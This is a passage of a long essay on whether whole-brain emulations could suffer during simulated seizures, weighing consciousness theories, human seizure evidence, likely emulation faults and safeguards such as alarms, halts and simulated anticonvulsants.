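Intense firing can lower Φ because changing one neuron's state may no longer change what the others do. Take eight neurons, each connected to all the others, and let each fire if at least two of the others fired a moment earlier. If all eight are firing, 219 of the 256 possible previous states would have produced this result, so the present state gives only $\log_2(256/219)$, or about 0.2 bits, of information about the previous one. If all eight are silent, only nine previous states are possible, and the present state gives 4.8 bits. Φ counts only information beyond what the parts provide separately, so these figures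 are not Φ values. But in similar small networks, Balduzzi and Tononi found that Φ was highest at intermediate firing rates and fell to zero when every element fired.

Tononi and Koch accept the odd implication that a nearly silent cortex could be conscious, as long as its neurons could still fire. Neurons that a drug had switched off would contribute nothing. In a seizure, neurons that fire near their maximum rate whatever input they receive would similarly contribute little or nothing.

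Tononi and Koch attribute unconsciousness in generalized seizures to weaker and more stereotyped interactions between cortical regions. A less complete breakdown of these interactions might divide experience rather than end it. They predict that if the fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres gradually lost their effect, one mind would suddenly become two. They also ask whether a small island of working cortex in a damaged brain could feel pain or hear sound. The same question would apply to parts of the cortex isolated by a seizure.

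IIT also holds that consciousness depends on causes and effects in the physical hardware, whatever program is running. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to simple networks of logic units and to a basic computer that simulated them perfectly. By IIT's measures, the computer did not have the same experience as the network, regardless of what the network did. Tononi and Koch conclude that a conventional digital computer would experience next to nothing even while faithfully simulating a human brain. If so, a simulated seizure would cause no suffering in most emulations, because they would experience next to nothing even when running normally.

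Different hardware could change that conclusion. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an ordinary computer breaks down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, but a silicon brain with a causal structure like ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. An emulation that felt nothing on an ordinary computer might therefore feel terror on a machine whose physical connections matched those of a brain.

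### Local feedback and raw emotion

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that a person consciously sees or hears something when later sensory areas send signals back to earlier ones, even if the information never reaches a global workspace that would make it available for memory and speech. On this theory, a seizure would remove the experience only if it disrupted this feedback.

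Sumsky and colleagues found that during absence seizures in rats, a tone still reached the auditory cortex but barely affected the anterior insula. Workspace theory suggests that the rats did not consciously hear the tone, because the signal did not spread. Under recurrent processing theory, they may have consciously heard it but been unable to act on it. The recordings cannot show which interpretation is correct, partly because a strong response in the auditory cortex does not prove that the feedback required by recurrent processing theory was intact.

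A runaway loop doesn't necessarily count as recurrent processing just because its neurons excite one another. The stuck smell circuit in the simulated fly responded almost identically to unrelated odours, so it was hardly processing smells.

Some theories of emotion place feeling outside the cortex. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that raw emotions such as fear arise in evolutionarily old circuits deep in the brain, including parts of the midbrain. If so, terror could persist through a seizure that disabled the cortex, as long as those circuits still worked. Others argue that these circuits produce only automatic responses and that feeling afraid requires the cortex. Stimulating the amygdala often changes a patient's heart rate without causing reported fear, which somewhat supports this view. But the amygdala is only one part of the system, and patients need the cortex to report what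 they feel, so their reports could miss a feeling that arose elsewhere.

On Panksepp's view, an emulation's capacity for fear would depend on which parts of the brain the modeller included. Raw fear might require a simulated brainstem, which might be able to suffer even without a cortex.

### Measuring complexity during seizures

Both workspace theory and IIT predict that consciousness fades when brain activity becomes too uniform. Researchers can test this by stimulating the cortex and measuring how complex its response is. Tononi and Koch describe experiments in which a magnetic pulse set off widespread, varied activity in conscious people. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the response either stayed local or spread in a stereotyped form. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how hard the response is to compress, fell in every person tested who had lost consciousness.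 But when *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* appeared in 2013, there were no such data for seizures that impair consciousness.

Researchers have more often measured the complexity of ongoing activity. El Youssef and colleagues linked altered awareness in temporal lobe seizures to a fall in permutation entropy. The fall was mostly in the temporal lobes in the nine seizures that preserved consciousness, but extended across both hemispheres in the 20 that profoundly altered it. A drop of 0.135 separated these two groups perfectly, but the researchers had chosen that cutoff using the same seizures. Another seven seizures that moderately altered consciousness fell on both sides of the cutoff.

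Bratu, El Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of neural complexity and consciousness in temporal lobe seizures*, tried to preserve complexity as well as measure it. They triggered seizures in eight patients by stimulating the hippocampus. In some of these seizures they also stimulated the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, at 130 Hz for about six seconds. They compared 11 pairs of seizures, one in each pair with pulvinar stimulation and one without. In nine pairs, entropy fell significantly less with pulvinar stimulation. Consciousness tended to be better preserved when entropy fell less (rank correlation 0.77).

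Consciousness improved with pulvinar stimulation in five pairs of seizures, stayed the same in five and was slightly worse in one. In four of the unchanged pairs, the patient had been fully conscious without stimulation, so there was no room for improvement. But the evidence that stimulation helped is weaker than these counts suggest, because some seizures appear in more than one pair. One patient had two unstimulated seizures, which scored 0 and 9 on the Consciousness Seizure Scale, where 9 is the most severe alteration. The largest apparent benefit came from comparing the seizure that scored 9 with the same patient's stimulated seizure, which scored 0. Ordinary variation between seizures could explain that difference.

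In *Consciousness transitions during epilepsy seizures through the lens of integrated information theory*, Baglivo, Campora and colleagues (2024) estimated integrated information in 26 focal seizures from six patients. They calculated how much information the earlier signals from six electrodes carried about the later ones, then subtracted the information carried by two subgroups of those electrodes taken separately. The size of the change in integrated information at seizure onset correlated strongly with the loss of consciousness when the electrodes lay outside the area where the seizure began (0.78), and less strongly when they lay inside it (0.46). The power of the signals outside that area correlated more weakly (0.37, not statistically significant). During seizures, the regions became more tightly coupled but less specialized, as the theory would predict.

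This estimate is not IIT's own Φ, which depends on what a system would do in every possible state, not just the states it visits. Such estimates can also mislead. *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography* found that, in healthy volunteers under anaesthesia, a different estimate tended to follow the strength of the EEG signal rather than simply falling when people stopped responding. All three seizure studies also used the Consciousness Seizure Scale, so some of the correlations may reflect forgetting.

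Seizure activity can be repetitive without being uniform. Hull and colleagues found that absence seizures in the same mouse drifted out of step with one another within a second, although the timing between brain regions stayed much the same. Six patterns accounted for about 90% of the variation in the recordings. The researchers describe the activity as chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow quickly, but confined to a narrow range. It is unclear whether this range is too narrow for any experience.

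### Could a simulated seizure be felt at all?

Seth gives another reason, besides IIT, to doubt that a simulation could have experiences. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defends the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Computational functionalism, by contrast, holds that the right computations are enough. Brains may do things that digital computers can only approximate. In a digital computation only the order of the steps matters, whereas a brain may depend on exact timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. Other biological functions, such as metabolism, need particular materials.

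Seth claims that a conscious artefact may have to be more like a living thing than a conventional computer is, though he does not rule out conscious artefacts or life that isn't based on carbon. If he is right, a digital emulation might have no experiences during a seizure or at any other time, however accurately it reproduced the brain's voltages.

*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026), a reply to biological naturalism, distinguishes between what biology is made of and what it does. Suppose surgeons replaced a crucial part of a patient's brain with a chip that processed information identically. The patient would behave as before and still report being conscious, so no experiment could support the claim that consciousness had gone because the chip was not alive. One could instead claim that living tissue processes information in ways that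 machines cannot match. This is testable, but its supporters would have to show both that the ability is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it.

Klatzmann and Doerig apply this to chaos. A digital computer rounds its numbers, so it cannot follow a chaotic system exactly. Weather models have the same limitation but still capture how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move. The same may be true of models of seizures. Two absence seizures in one mouse soon diverge, so an emulation could have the same kind of seizure without exactly copying a particular one.

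The argument about the chip shows that one form of biological naturalism is untestable, though its proponents acknowledge that this does not make it false. IIT's claim about computers is similarly untestable, because under IIT two systems can behave identically in every test and still differ in experience. An emulation that described its terror would not refute either view.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) makes the most detailed functionalist case and addresses the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. Kanai and Ma agree that representing a brain is not enough. A stored connectome does nothing, and a replayed recording cannot respond if someone changes one of its states. A running emulation might be different because its physical states could cause one another and respond to interference,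 as a brain's do. If consciousness depends on that organization, an emulation that has it is conscious. Someone who denies this must explain what the emulation lacks and why it matters.

The conclusion is conditional, because Kanai and Ma do not show that consciousness depends on such organization or that ordinary computers can have it. They question IIT's choice of hardware components as the units of analysis, since a pattern spread across many components might describe the system better. They also question IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one scale. Without that rule, an emulation might have experiences at the scale of its simulated neurons, regardless of what was true at the scale of its transistors. But they offer no rule for choosing the right scale.

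No emulation will match a brain perfectly, so Kanai and Ma add an assumption about near matches:

$$d_Q \leq L\,d_K$$

Here $d_K$ is the difference in causal organization between two systems, $d_Q$ is the difference in their experiences, and $L$ is a constant. If $L$ is moderate, a small error in the copy changes its experience only slightly.

Seizures challenge this assumption. In a network close to instability, a small error in the strength of inhibition can turn ordinary activity into runaway excitation, and perhaps calm into terror or unconsciousness. The assumption then holds only if $L$ is very large or $d_K$ gives great weight to errors that affect stability. Functionalism therefore does not imply that an unstable emulation feels what the healthy original felt. A biological brain in the same kind of seizure would be a better guide to the emulation's experience.

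### Where the theories agree and divide

Intense firing is not enough for experience under any of these theories. If every neuron in a brain fired in step, or at its maximum rate regardless of input, the workspace would have nothing specific to broadcast, integrated information would be close to zero, feedback would carry no information about the senses, and the circuits for emotion could not work normally. Fully uniform activity is therefore unlikely to produce experience. Cavanna and Ali likewise describe generalized seizures as involving minimal subjective experience.

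Real seizures are rarely that uniform, and the theories give different answers for partial ones. These are the likely answers for a biological brain:

| Theory | A discharge that the rest of the brain does not register | Communication across the cortex fails, but smaller circuits work |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Not felt | No experience |
| Integrated information | Felt only if the area belongs to a complex | Perhaps several faint, separate experiences |
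| Recurrent processing | Could be felt if local feedback still works | Isolated sensations possible |
| Subcortical emotion | Could be felt if it drives the circuits for emotion | Raw fear possible |

The disagreement matters most early in a seizure. In the tonic-clonic seizures that Juan and colleagues analysed, most patients had stopped responding before the convulsion began. If broadcasting had already failed, workspace theory implies that they felt nothing from then on. The other theories allow that they may have felt pain or fear they could not report. Baglivo and colleagues note that recent tests of the leading theories have been inconclusive, so no theory can yet rule out suffering during that time.

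## Which state an unstable emulation would be in

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist then at Oxford University, thinks people should treat an emulated animal like the real one unless there is evidence that it isn't conscious. When Ars Technica asked him what such evidence would be, he said a simple case would be electrical activity unlike a real animal's. If the emulation had the equivalent of an epileptic seizure, he said, there would be "likely no consciousness", but that would be closer to "something that might be worrisome".

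Sandberg did not explain the worry. He may have meant that a simulation that can have a seizure is close enough to a real brain to be conscious at other times. But a surge of firing is poor evidence of that closeness unless it starts, spreads and stops as a real seizure does, because runaway firing can also happen in Brunel's randomly wired networks, which don't copy any animal's brain.

Whether "likely no consciousness" is right depends on the fault. An emulation could plausibly have any of these five:

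| Fault | Activity in the network | Nearest human state |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate saturation | Almost every neuron fires near its maximum rate from the start | The height of a tonic-clonic seizure |
| Spreading surge | Normal running, then runaway excitation that spreads over seconds | A focal seizure that becomes tonic-clonic |
| Stuck fear circuit | Self-sustaining activity in the circuits for fear, normal activity elsewhere | Ictal fear with consciousness preserved |
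| Mild disinhibition | Slightly weak inhibition everywhere, but no seizure | A small dose of a convulsant drug |
| Spike-and-wave rhythm | Many regions locked to a few cycles per second | An absence seizure |

What follows assumes that the emulation could have experiences when running normally. If it could not, none of these faults would hurt it.

### Saturation from the first step

Sandberg's conclusion fits this fault best. If every neuron fires at its limit regardless of input, none of the theories discussed earlier predicts any experience. The case against experience is even stronger than the comparison with human seizures suggests, because a saturated model neuron can fire hundreds of times per second. In the convulsions that Juan and colleagues recorded, neurons fired far more slowly, at roughly two to three times their normal rate.

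The comparison is weaker if only part of the network is saturated. A convulsion in a person almost always disables the systems needed for consciousness, but a modelling error could saturate most of a network and leave some circuits working. An operator who looked only at the average firing rate could miss those circuits.

The start of the run is a smaller concern because it leaves little time for terror. At the growth rate in the earlier two-population example, where activity doubles every 62 milliseconds, a network would go from one spike per second to 100 in about 0.4 seconds. The team's next steps may matter more. They will probably adjust the settings and try again, and the emulation may pass through several of the other faults between saturation and normal running.

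### Normal running, then a surge that spreads

Before electroconvulsive therapy, psychiatrists deliberately caused this kind of seizure by injecting patients with metrazol (pentylenetetrazol). *Dogs as a Natural Animal Model of Epilepsy* explains that the drug works mainly by blocking inhibition by GABA.

According to Time's *Death for Sanity*, the patient coughed about half a minute after an injection, looked around the room in terror, twitched and went rigid, then convulsed for a minute or two. Patients commonly reported a flash of blinding light and an "aura of terror", and almost none submitted willingly. *Convulsive therapy turns 75* also mentions intense anxiety and fear before the fit, and notes that the first patients were too ill to complain of it.

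An emulation with a spreading surge would probably have an aura and then lose consciousness as the activity took over more of its brain. The aura might be frightening, but it could also be a smell, a flash or déjà vu, depending on where the surge began. "Likely no consciousness" may therefore be true only of the end of such a seizure.

It is hard to say how long the beginning of the seizure would last. In a person, the seizure has to exhaust the inhibition in its path, which takes seconds. A plain integrate-and-fire network has no such process and could go from normal activity to saturation in less than a second, with no time for an aura. A more faithful emulation might therefore suffer longer from the same initial error. The metrazol reports are also harder to interpret, because patients who had received the injection before had good reason to dread it.

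### Activity stuck in the circuits for fear

Sandberg's conclusion is probably wrong here. People with ictal fear can be fully conscious, and some scream, hide or phone their parents for help. If the rest of the emulation kept working, the emulation might be terrified and understand everything going on around it.

The emulation might also stay terrified. Ictal fear in a person usually ends within a couple of minutes, but a self-sustaining loop might never end. Minnick and colleagues built a fly network in which weak input was enough to switch on a loop that stayed on after the input stopped. A similar loop among an emulation's fear circuits could make a moment of ordinary fright permanent.

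Runaway firing in an emulation's fear circuit might not produce fear. Nobody has established which circuits produce ictal fear, and strong stimulation of the amygdala frightened only one of the nine patients in Inman and colleagues' experiment. Seizures may cause fear by disturbing several regions in turn, and a loop firing at a constant rate would not do that. A stuck fear circuit might also be as empty of experience as the fly's stuck smell circuit. However, smelling requires telling one odour from another, and terror may require much less, since some frightened patients cannot name anything they were afraid of.

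### Slightly weak inhibition everywhere

Metrazol also provides the closest human evidence for this fault. In *The Therapeutic Significance of Fear in the Metrazol Treatment of Schizophrenia*, Cohen (1939) injected very small amounts slowly into a vein, which largely avoided convulsions. In 20 patients with schizophrenia, this produced a state that Cohen considered similar, if not identical, to fear and that lasted from a few minutes to several hours.

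Cohen tested whether fear made metrazol treatment work. He induced fear in each patient on ten successive days and compared the results a month later with those of ten daily convulsions in the same group. The fear helped less than the convulsions. Cohen distinguished this induced fear from patients' fear of the treatment, so the drug itself seems to have caused it.

The beta-carboline FG 7142 also causes anxiety in people, but it acts at a different site on the GABA receptor than metrazol does. Since two drugs that weaken inhibition in different ways can both cause fear without a seizure, weak inhibition itself is a likely cause of the fear.

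An emulation with this fault might be anxious for as long as its settings stayed wrong. It would be awake and could probably report the anxiety if it had a way to speak and somebody asked. Because the fault doesn't cause runaway activity, operators might mistake the emulation for a healthy one with an anxious temperament.

The body is the weakest part of the comparison. Doctors also used metrazol to stimulate breathing and circulation, so the body's reactions may have caused some of the fear, as they may have with FG 7142. Cohen's patients were seriously ill, and other people might have reacted differently.

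### A spike-and-wave rhythm

An emulation in this state would most likely experience little or nothing, as people do during absence seizures. Sandberg would probably be right again. A person's gap in experience lasts seconds, but an emulation's could last until somebody stopped the run.

This comparison could mislead, because similar waves can have different causes. The rhythm of an absence seizure involves both the cortex and the thalamus. An emulation of the cortex alone has no thalamus, so a rhythm that looked the same would need another cause, and it might leave the cortex freer to process information between the peaks. An operator could check whether individual neurons still spiked differently in response to different sounds or images. If they did, the resemblance to an absence seizure would be superficial.

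### No arousal system to switch off

If Liu and colleagues are right, a temporal lobe seizure can make a person unconscious by suppressing the arousal systems below the cortex, without reaching most of the cortex itself.

Many emulations would lack those systems. The mouse simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer includes only the cortex, about 10 million of the animal's 70 million neurons. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that it also leaves out the effects of neuromodulators, the chemicals through which arousal systems largely act.

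To make such a cortex behave as if awake, a modeller would have to supply a substitute, such as a steady input to every neuron. A seizure in the simulated hippocampus could not turn that input off. So the same discharge that would leave a patient blank and unresponsive might leave the emulation conscious throughout, perhaps still feeling the fear with which the seizure began. Without a substitute, the cortex might never wake up.

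An emulation would need acetylcholine's slower effects as well as the brainstem's neurons. In the fly models, acetylcholine only excites the next cell for a few milliseconds. In a mammal, it also changes how the cortex responds over much longer periods. If an emulation left this out, its arousal system could stop firing during a seizure with little effect on the cortex.

### Seizures with nothing to stop them

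Most human seizures stop by themselves. *Multifocal Initiation of Spreading Depolarization by Generalized Tonic-Clonic Seizures* lists several proposed reasons, including exhausted neurons, a build-up of potassium and adenosine outside them, energy failure and stronger inhibition. It adds spreading depolarization, a wave that moves through the tissue and almost completely removes the cells' normal voltage. Scientists still disagree about which of these matters most.

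Changes in ion concentrations inside and outside neurons may be one way that seizures end. Neurons take in sodium when they fire, and a pump pushes it out in exchange for potassium. Each cycle of the pump moves more positive charge out than in, which makes the neuron harder to fire. *Focal seizures are organized by feedback between neural activity and ion concentration* describes a computer model in which sodium built up inside the cells during a seizure and made the pump run faster. The seizure stopped once the potassium outside had fallen while the sodium inside was still high. But *Pathophysiology of Status Epilepticus Revisited* reports that further research has not confirmed an earlier model in which rising sodium ended the seizure.

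Neurons also become more acidic as a seizure continues. According to *Ion dynamics during seizures*, acid weakens one kind of excitatory receptor, strengthens GABA receptors and reduces the electrical coupling between cells, all of which should calm a network. Active tissue also releases adenosine, which suppresses firing and reduces the release of glutamate, according to *State-Dependent Modulation of Neurotransmitter Systems in Epilepsy*. Energy may matter too, and *Bioenergetic Mechanisms of Seizure Control* considers whether neurons in a seizure use energy faster than the blood can supply it.

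A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has none of these limits on firing, so it can fire its millionth spike as easily as its first. Even the detailed seizure simulation in *A model for focal seizure onset, propagation, evolution, and progression* holds every ion concentration constant except that of chloride inside cells.

Modellers may leave out some of these processes deliberately. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that cell metabolism and local blood flow may affect behaviour in ways that are very hard to detect without specific tests. They add that some limits, such as a finite supply of oxygen, may be undesirable in an emulation. But an unlimited supply could remove something that ends seizures, and modellers would not see the loss until the emulation had a seizure.

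A person whose seizure does not stop is in a medical emergency. *Adult Status Epilepticus* describes how blood pressure, blood sugar and blood flow to the brain fall after about an hour, while the brain's demand for energy stays high. An emulation has no body that could fail in this way, so if it also lacked the brain's mechanisms for stopping a seizure, neither recovery nor death would end the seizure. An emulation that the seizure had made unconscious might lose only time, but one whose seizure was confined to circuits for fear might stay afraid for as long as the seizure continued.

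### Restarts and clock speed

Software that manages long computing jobs often restarts a run after a crash. Suppose an emulation runs normally for 40 seconds, has a frightening aura for 20 seconds and then saturates. A monitor stops the run as soon as it saturates, and another program restarts it from the same saved state. At real-time speed, the emulation would run 480 times in an eight-hour night and spend 2 hours and 40 minutes in fear. Each run stops just as consciousness would probably fade, so the emulation keeps repeating the terrifying part of the seizure without reaching the loss of consciousness that would end the terror.

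If every run used the same random numbers, all 480 would be identical. One could argue that repeating an experience exactly does not add to it, but nobody knows whether that is true. It would be safer to limit restarts and to require a person to examine the first failure before a second run.

If an emulation ran slower than real time, its seizures would last longer for an outside observer. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku ran 32 times slower, and at that speed a two-minute seizure would take 64 minutes to compute. An operator would have more than ten minutes to notice a 20-second aura. If the emulation had experiences, it would presumably still experience the seizure as two minutes long, since its thoughts would slow by the same factor.

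Ars Technica mentions that software brains might one day run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, more than 11 days of simulated time would pass before a monitor with a one-second delay reacted. The emulation's own clock would therefore have to trigger the halt, for example after ten simulated milliseconds of abnormal activity.

### Treating an emulation like the corresponding animal

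*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. Under this principle, emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica). Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so he prefers to be cautious.

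His example is a laboratory rat. Under animal research rules, pinching a rat's tail for no reason is a serious matter, and the principle would apply the same standard to someone who used virtual reality gloves to pinch a simulated rat's tail. By the same reasoning, a scientist who needed permission to give a rat seizures would also need it to give them to an emulated rat. The principle requires very little for an emulated fly, because even strict laboratories place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates.

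The principle still applies during a seizure if the emulation runs normally between seizures, even though Sandberg himself treats a seizure as evidence against consciousness. A dog likewise keeps its claim to care during a convulsion, because it was conscious shortly before and will be again, and a vet would try to prevent the next seizure.

The principle is harder to apply when no animal corresponds to the emulation. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first Emma's activity is barely coherent. It resembles dreaming or psychosis after the equivalent of several million years of adjustment, and becomes coherent thought after about another million. For much of that time, Emma's brain is in states well outside the normal human range.

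The company could watch for patterns that accompany pain in humans and steer Emma away from them, but Bradley and Saad argue that such monitoring is unreliable when neuroscientists have never studied the states in question. Emma might also suffer in ways that no human can undergo or imagine. Bradley and Saad add that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, not suffering itself. If an emulation's cries for help embarrassed its owners, they might remove its ability to speak before they stopped its seizures.

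The five faults are closer to human experience than most of Emma's states, because each has at least a rough counterpart in patients. But no patient has been in one of those states for a month, and the longer a fault lasts, the less we can infer about it from human evidence.

### Alarms

An alarm on the average firing rate takes little compute and catches saturation quickly, but it can easily miss a stuck fear circuit. If 1% of the neurons jump from 5 to 50 spikes per second and the rest stay at 5, the average rises only to 5.45. Separate alarms for each region would help, but someone has to decide what rate is normal in each one, often without recordings from living brains.

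Synchrony requires a different measure. Count the spikes that $N$ neurons fire in each very short window of time, and divide the variance of that count by its mean:

$$F = \frac{\text{Var}(n)}{\bar{n}}$$

If each neuron fires in a given window with probability $p$, and at most once, then $F = 1 - p$ when the neurons are independent and $F = N(1 - p)$ when they always fire together. For 1,000 neurons with $p = 0.05$, $F$ is 0.95 in the first case and 950 in the second, but the average rate is the same, so a rate alarm can miss synchrony. If every neuron fires in every window, $p$ is 1 and $F$ is zero, so a synchrony alarm can miss complete saturation. An emulation therefore needs both alarms. The synchrony alarm will also give false alarms, because healthy brains synchronize in sleep and during many ordinary rhythms.

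Neither alarm is likely to detect mild disinhibition. One way to detect it would be to give the network a tiny pulse and time its recovery. In the stable version of the two-population model, with $w_{EI} = 2.5$, a disturbance fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. With $w_{EI} = 1.7$, just above the 1.6 at which inhibition can no longer keep the network stable, the time constant is 68 milliseconds. The network is still stable, but its slow recovery shows that it is close to instability. The pulse carries a small risk, since it could push a bistable network into the state the test is meant to help prevent.

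### Automatic halts

An operator can stop an emulated brain without damaging it, which no doctor can do with a patient's brain. If the program saves the emulation's state when it halts, the operator can restart it later from the same point. No simulated activity takes place in between, so there should be no suffering either.

A false alarm wastes some computing time and delays the work. The harm is more serious when nobody knows how to repair the fault, because an emulation frozen in an archive may be spared a seizure but never run again. BioEdge asks whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies of its software survive, and whether deleting copies respects its dignity. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve this problem, because somebody would still have to decide when to make them and guarantee that nobody later deletes them.

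A halt can also come too late. A trigger based on widespread synchrony or a very high firing rate will usually miss the aura. If the saved state already contains the seizure, resuming from it will continue the seizure, so the operator would have to return to an earlier state and change whatever caused the fault.

### Staged starts

A team could start an emulation one region at a time instead of switching on the whole brain at once. For a similar measurement, Minnick and colleagues divided the fly's nervous system into 24 regions, drove each one alone at 40 spikes per second and recorded how the others responded. Of the 552 possible pairs of different regions, 139 showed a clear response. Before anyone connects a body or senses to an emulation, the same procedure could show which of its parts overreact.

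But in their results, three regions seemed to have no effect on any others, because most of the regions' outgoing connections were inhibitory and the rest of the network was silent. Inhibition cannot lower activity that is already zero, so a test that starts from silence reveals little about whether inhibition will be strong enough later.

Some faults, like the absence seizures that Hull and colleagues modelled, appear only when the parts are joined. Starting an emulation in stages also creates many partial brains, and a few theories allow that an isolated piece of cortex might have experiences.

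A team could instead start the whole network with strong inhibition and slowly reduce that inhibition, since a bistable network that begins quiet tends to stay quiet. But the network would remain vulnerable to a later disturbance.

The team could keep reducing inhibition until the first sign of trouble to find out how much margin is left. Researchers do this with dogs to test epilepsy drugs. *Dogs as a Natural Animal Model of Epilepsy* describes infusing metrazol into conscious beagles at 10 milligrams per kilogram per minute and stopping at the first twitch that affects the whole body, typically after about a minute and a half. The dose at that point is the animal's seizure threshold, and the equivalent for an emulation would be the amount of inhibition it can lose. But if Cohen's patients are any guide, an emulation might become frightened well before the first twitch, so the test could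 cause the fear it was meant to prevent. A team that had to run such a test could use an isolated circuit or a version without the regions most involved in emotion.

### Simulated anticonvulsants

Drugs such as diazepam strengthen inhibition by GABA throughout the brain. An operator could do the same in an emulation by multiplying the strength of the inhibitory synapses, but could also be much more selective. Minnick and colleagues corrected the fly's smell circuit by weakening a single class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

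Too much correction also does harm. When they removed those synapses' effect entirely, only 1.8% of the Kenyon cells responded to an odour, well below the 5 to 10% in a living fly. The responses to two different odours also overlapped more than at a factor of 0.1, where they were most distinct. Bradley and Saad make the related point that disabling an emulation's pain centre from the outset might reduce its suffering but would probably also impair its ability to function.

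The right dose of a simulated drug is hard to predict. Silencing the three largest types of the cells responsible left 25% of the Kenyon cells active, compared with the 46% predicted from silencing each type separately. A team that increased the dose in large steps could easily overshoot.

The emulation might also develop tolerance to a simulated drug. Suppose the drug doubles the effect of every inhibitory synapse onto excitatory neurons, and these synapses follow the inhibitory plasticity rule described earlier, which keeps the neurons near a target firing rate. Firing falls below the target, so the rule slowly weakens the synapses until inhibition with the drug is as strong as it was before the drug. In the two-population model, $w_{EI}$ would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. If someone then withdrew the drug suddenly, inhibition would be below the 1.6 needed for stability, and excitation would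 run away. The operator would have to reduce the drug gradually or switch off the plasticity first.

*Adult Status Epilepticus* cites evidence that a long seizure can alter GABA receptors so that benzodiazepines, such as diazepam, become less effective. *State-Dependent Modulation of Neurotransmitter Systems in Epilepsy* also describes inhibition failing during sustained seizures. A simple emulation with fixed synapses would not have this problem, but a detailed one might, so its operators should treat a seizure early or halt the emulation.

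Sandberg suggested to Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones, because a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This would help little with most of the five faults, because the suffering they would probably cause is fear. It could also mislead observers if it removed the signs of distress but not the distress itself.

### Why erasing the memory would not undo the suffering

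After a seizure, an operator could restore the emulation to a state saved before it began. The emulation would then not dread another attack, and restoring it would undo any synaptic changes that made a second seizure more likely.

It would not change what had already happened. The man who begged his mother to hold him remembered nothing afterwards, but he may still have been terrified at the time. A patient choosing between an anaesthetic and a drug that only erased the memory of the operation would have good reason to choose the anaesthetic. If suffering is bad because of how it feels, it is still bad when the person later forgets it.

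Later pleasure does not cancel the suffering either. Bradley and Saad discuss the proposal to compensate an emulation by giving it enough happiness to outweigh its suffering. They reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: a thief who pays back stolen money has still wronged the owner. And if the copy that suffered no longer exists, giving the restored copy a pleasant life does not compensate the one that suffered, at least on views that count them as different individuals.

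Erasing a run can make matters worse by destroying evidence. A restored emulation would sincerely report that it had never had a seizure, however many had been erased. Operators who relied on its reports would have no reason to look for the fault. The team should therefore keep the log of any run it erases and count the seizures recorded there as events that happened.

### Are present models too crude to matter?

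All this may be premature. The fly models give every neuron the same constants. The simulated mouse cortex has no plasticity and only a rough version of the senses, and Arkhipov himself cautioned that being able to run it does not make it realistic. Sandberg told Ars Technica that he was not worried about any simulation at the time.

The objection is probably right about today's models. No existing simulation comes close to behaving like the mammal it represents, and there is little reason to think that seizures in any of them hurt. It would be a mistake to slow epilepsy research to protect a network that almost certainly feels nothing, because that research could spare real people and animals from seizures.

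It is a weaker argument against preparing. Sandberg also expected to start worrying within a few years, and he said so no later than February 2015, when Robohub's *Whole brain emulation (WBE)* (2015) linked to the interview. Models have grown much larger since then. Arkhipov thinks a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, although making it realistic would take far more data. Researchers may also induce some future seizures deliberately, as in the epilepsy research the Allen Institute has proposed.

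A fault in a crude emulation can still be harmful if the emulation passes whatever threshold experience requires. The first emulations above that threshold will probably be the least accurate ones, with the most guesses about synapses and the fewest natural mechanisms for limiting excitation, which makes them the most likely to become unstable.

Attitudes may be easier to change now. Bradley and Saad argue that nobody yet has a financial reason to dismiss the interests of emulations, because useful ones are not imminent. They mention a 2024 paper on simulating the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, which asserted in passing that virtual interventions have no limits, unlike experiments on living people. That assumption was harmless for that model, but it could become a habit. The field is also small enough for a few people to set its standards. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate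 that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Linssen and Koene call for a minimum set of standard tests for emulations, aimed mainly at how well an emulation reproduces the original person's skills and behaviour. A stability test would be a natural addition. For an insect model, testers could record firing rates by region, give each region a brief input and check that the activity dies away. This would take little effort and would be worth doing even if the model felt nothing, because it would have detected the fly's stuck smell circuit.
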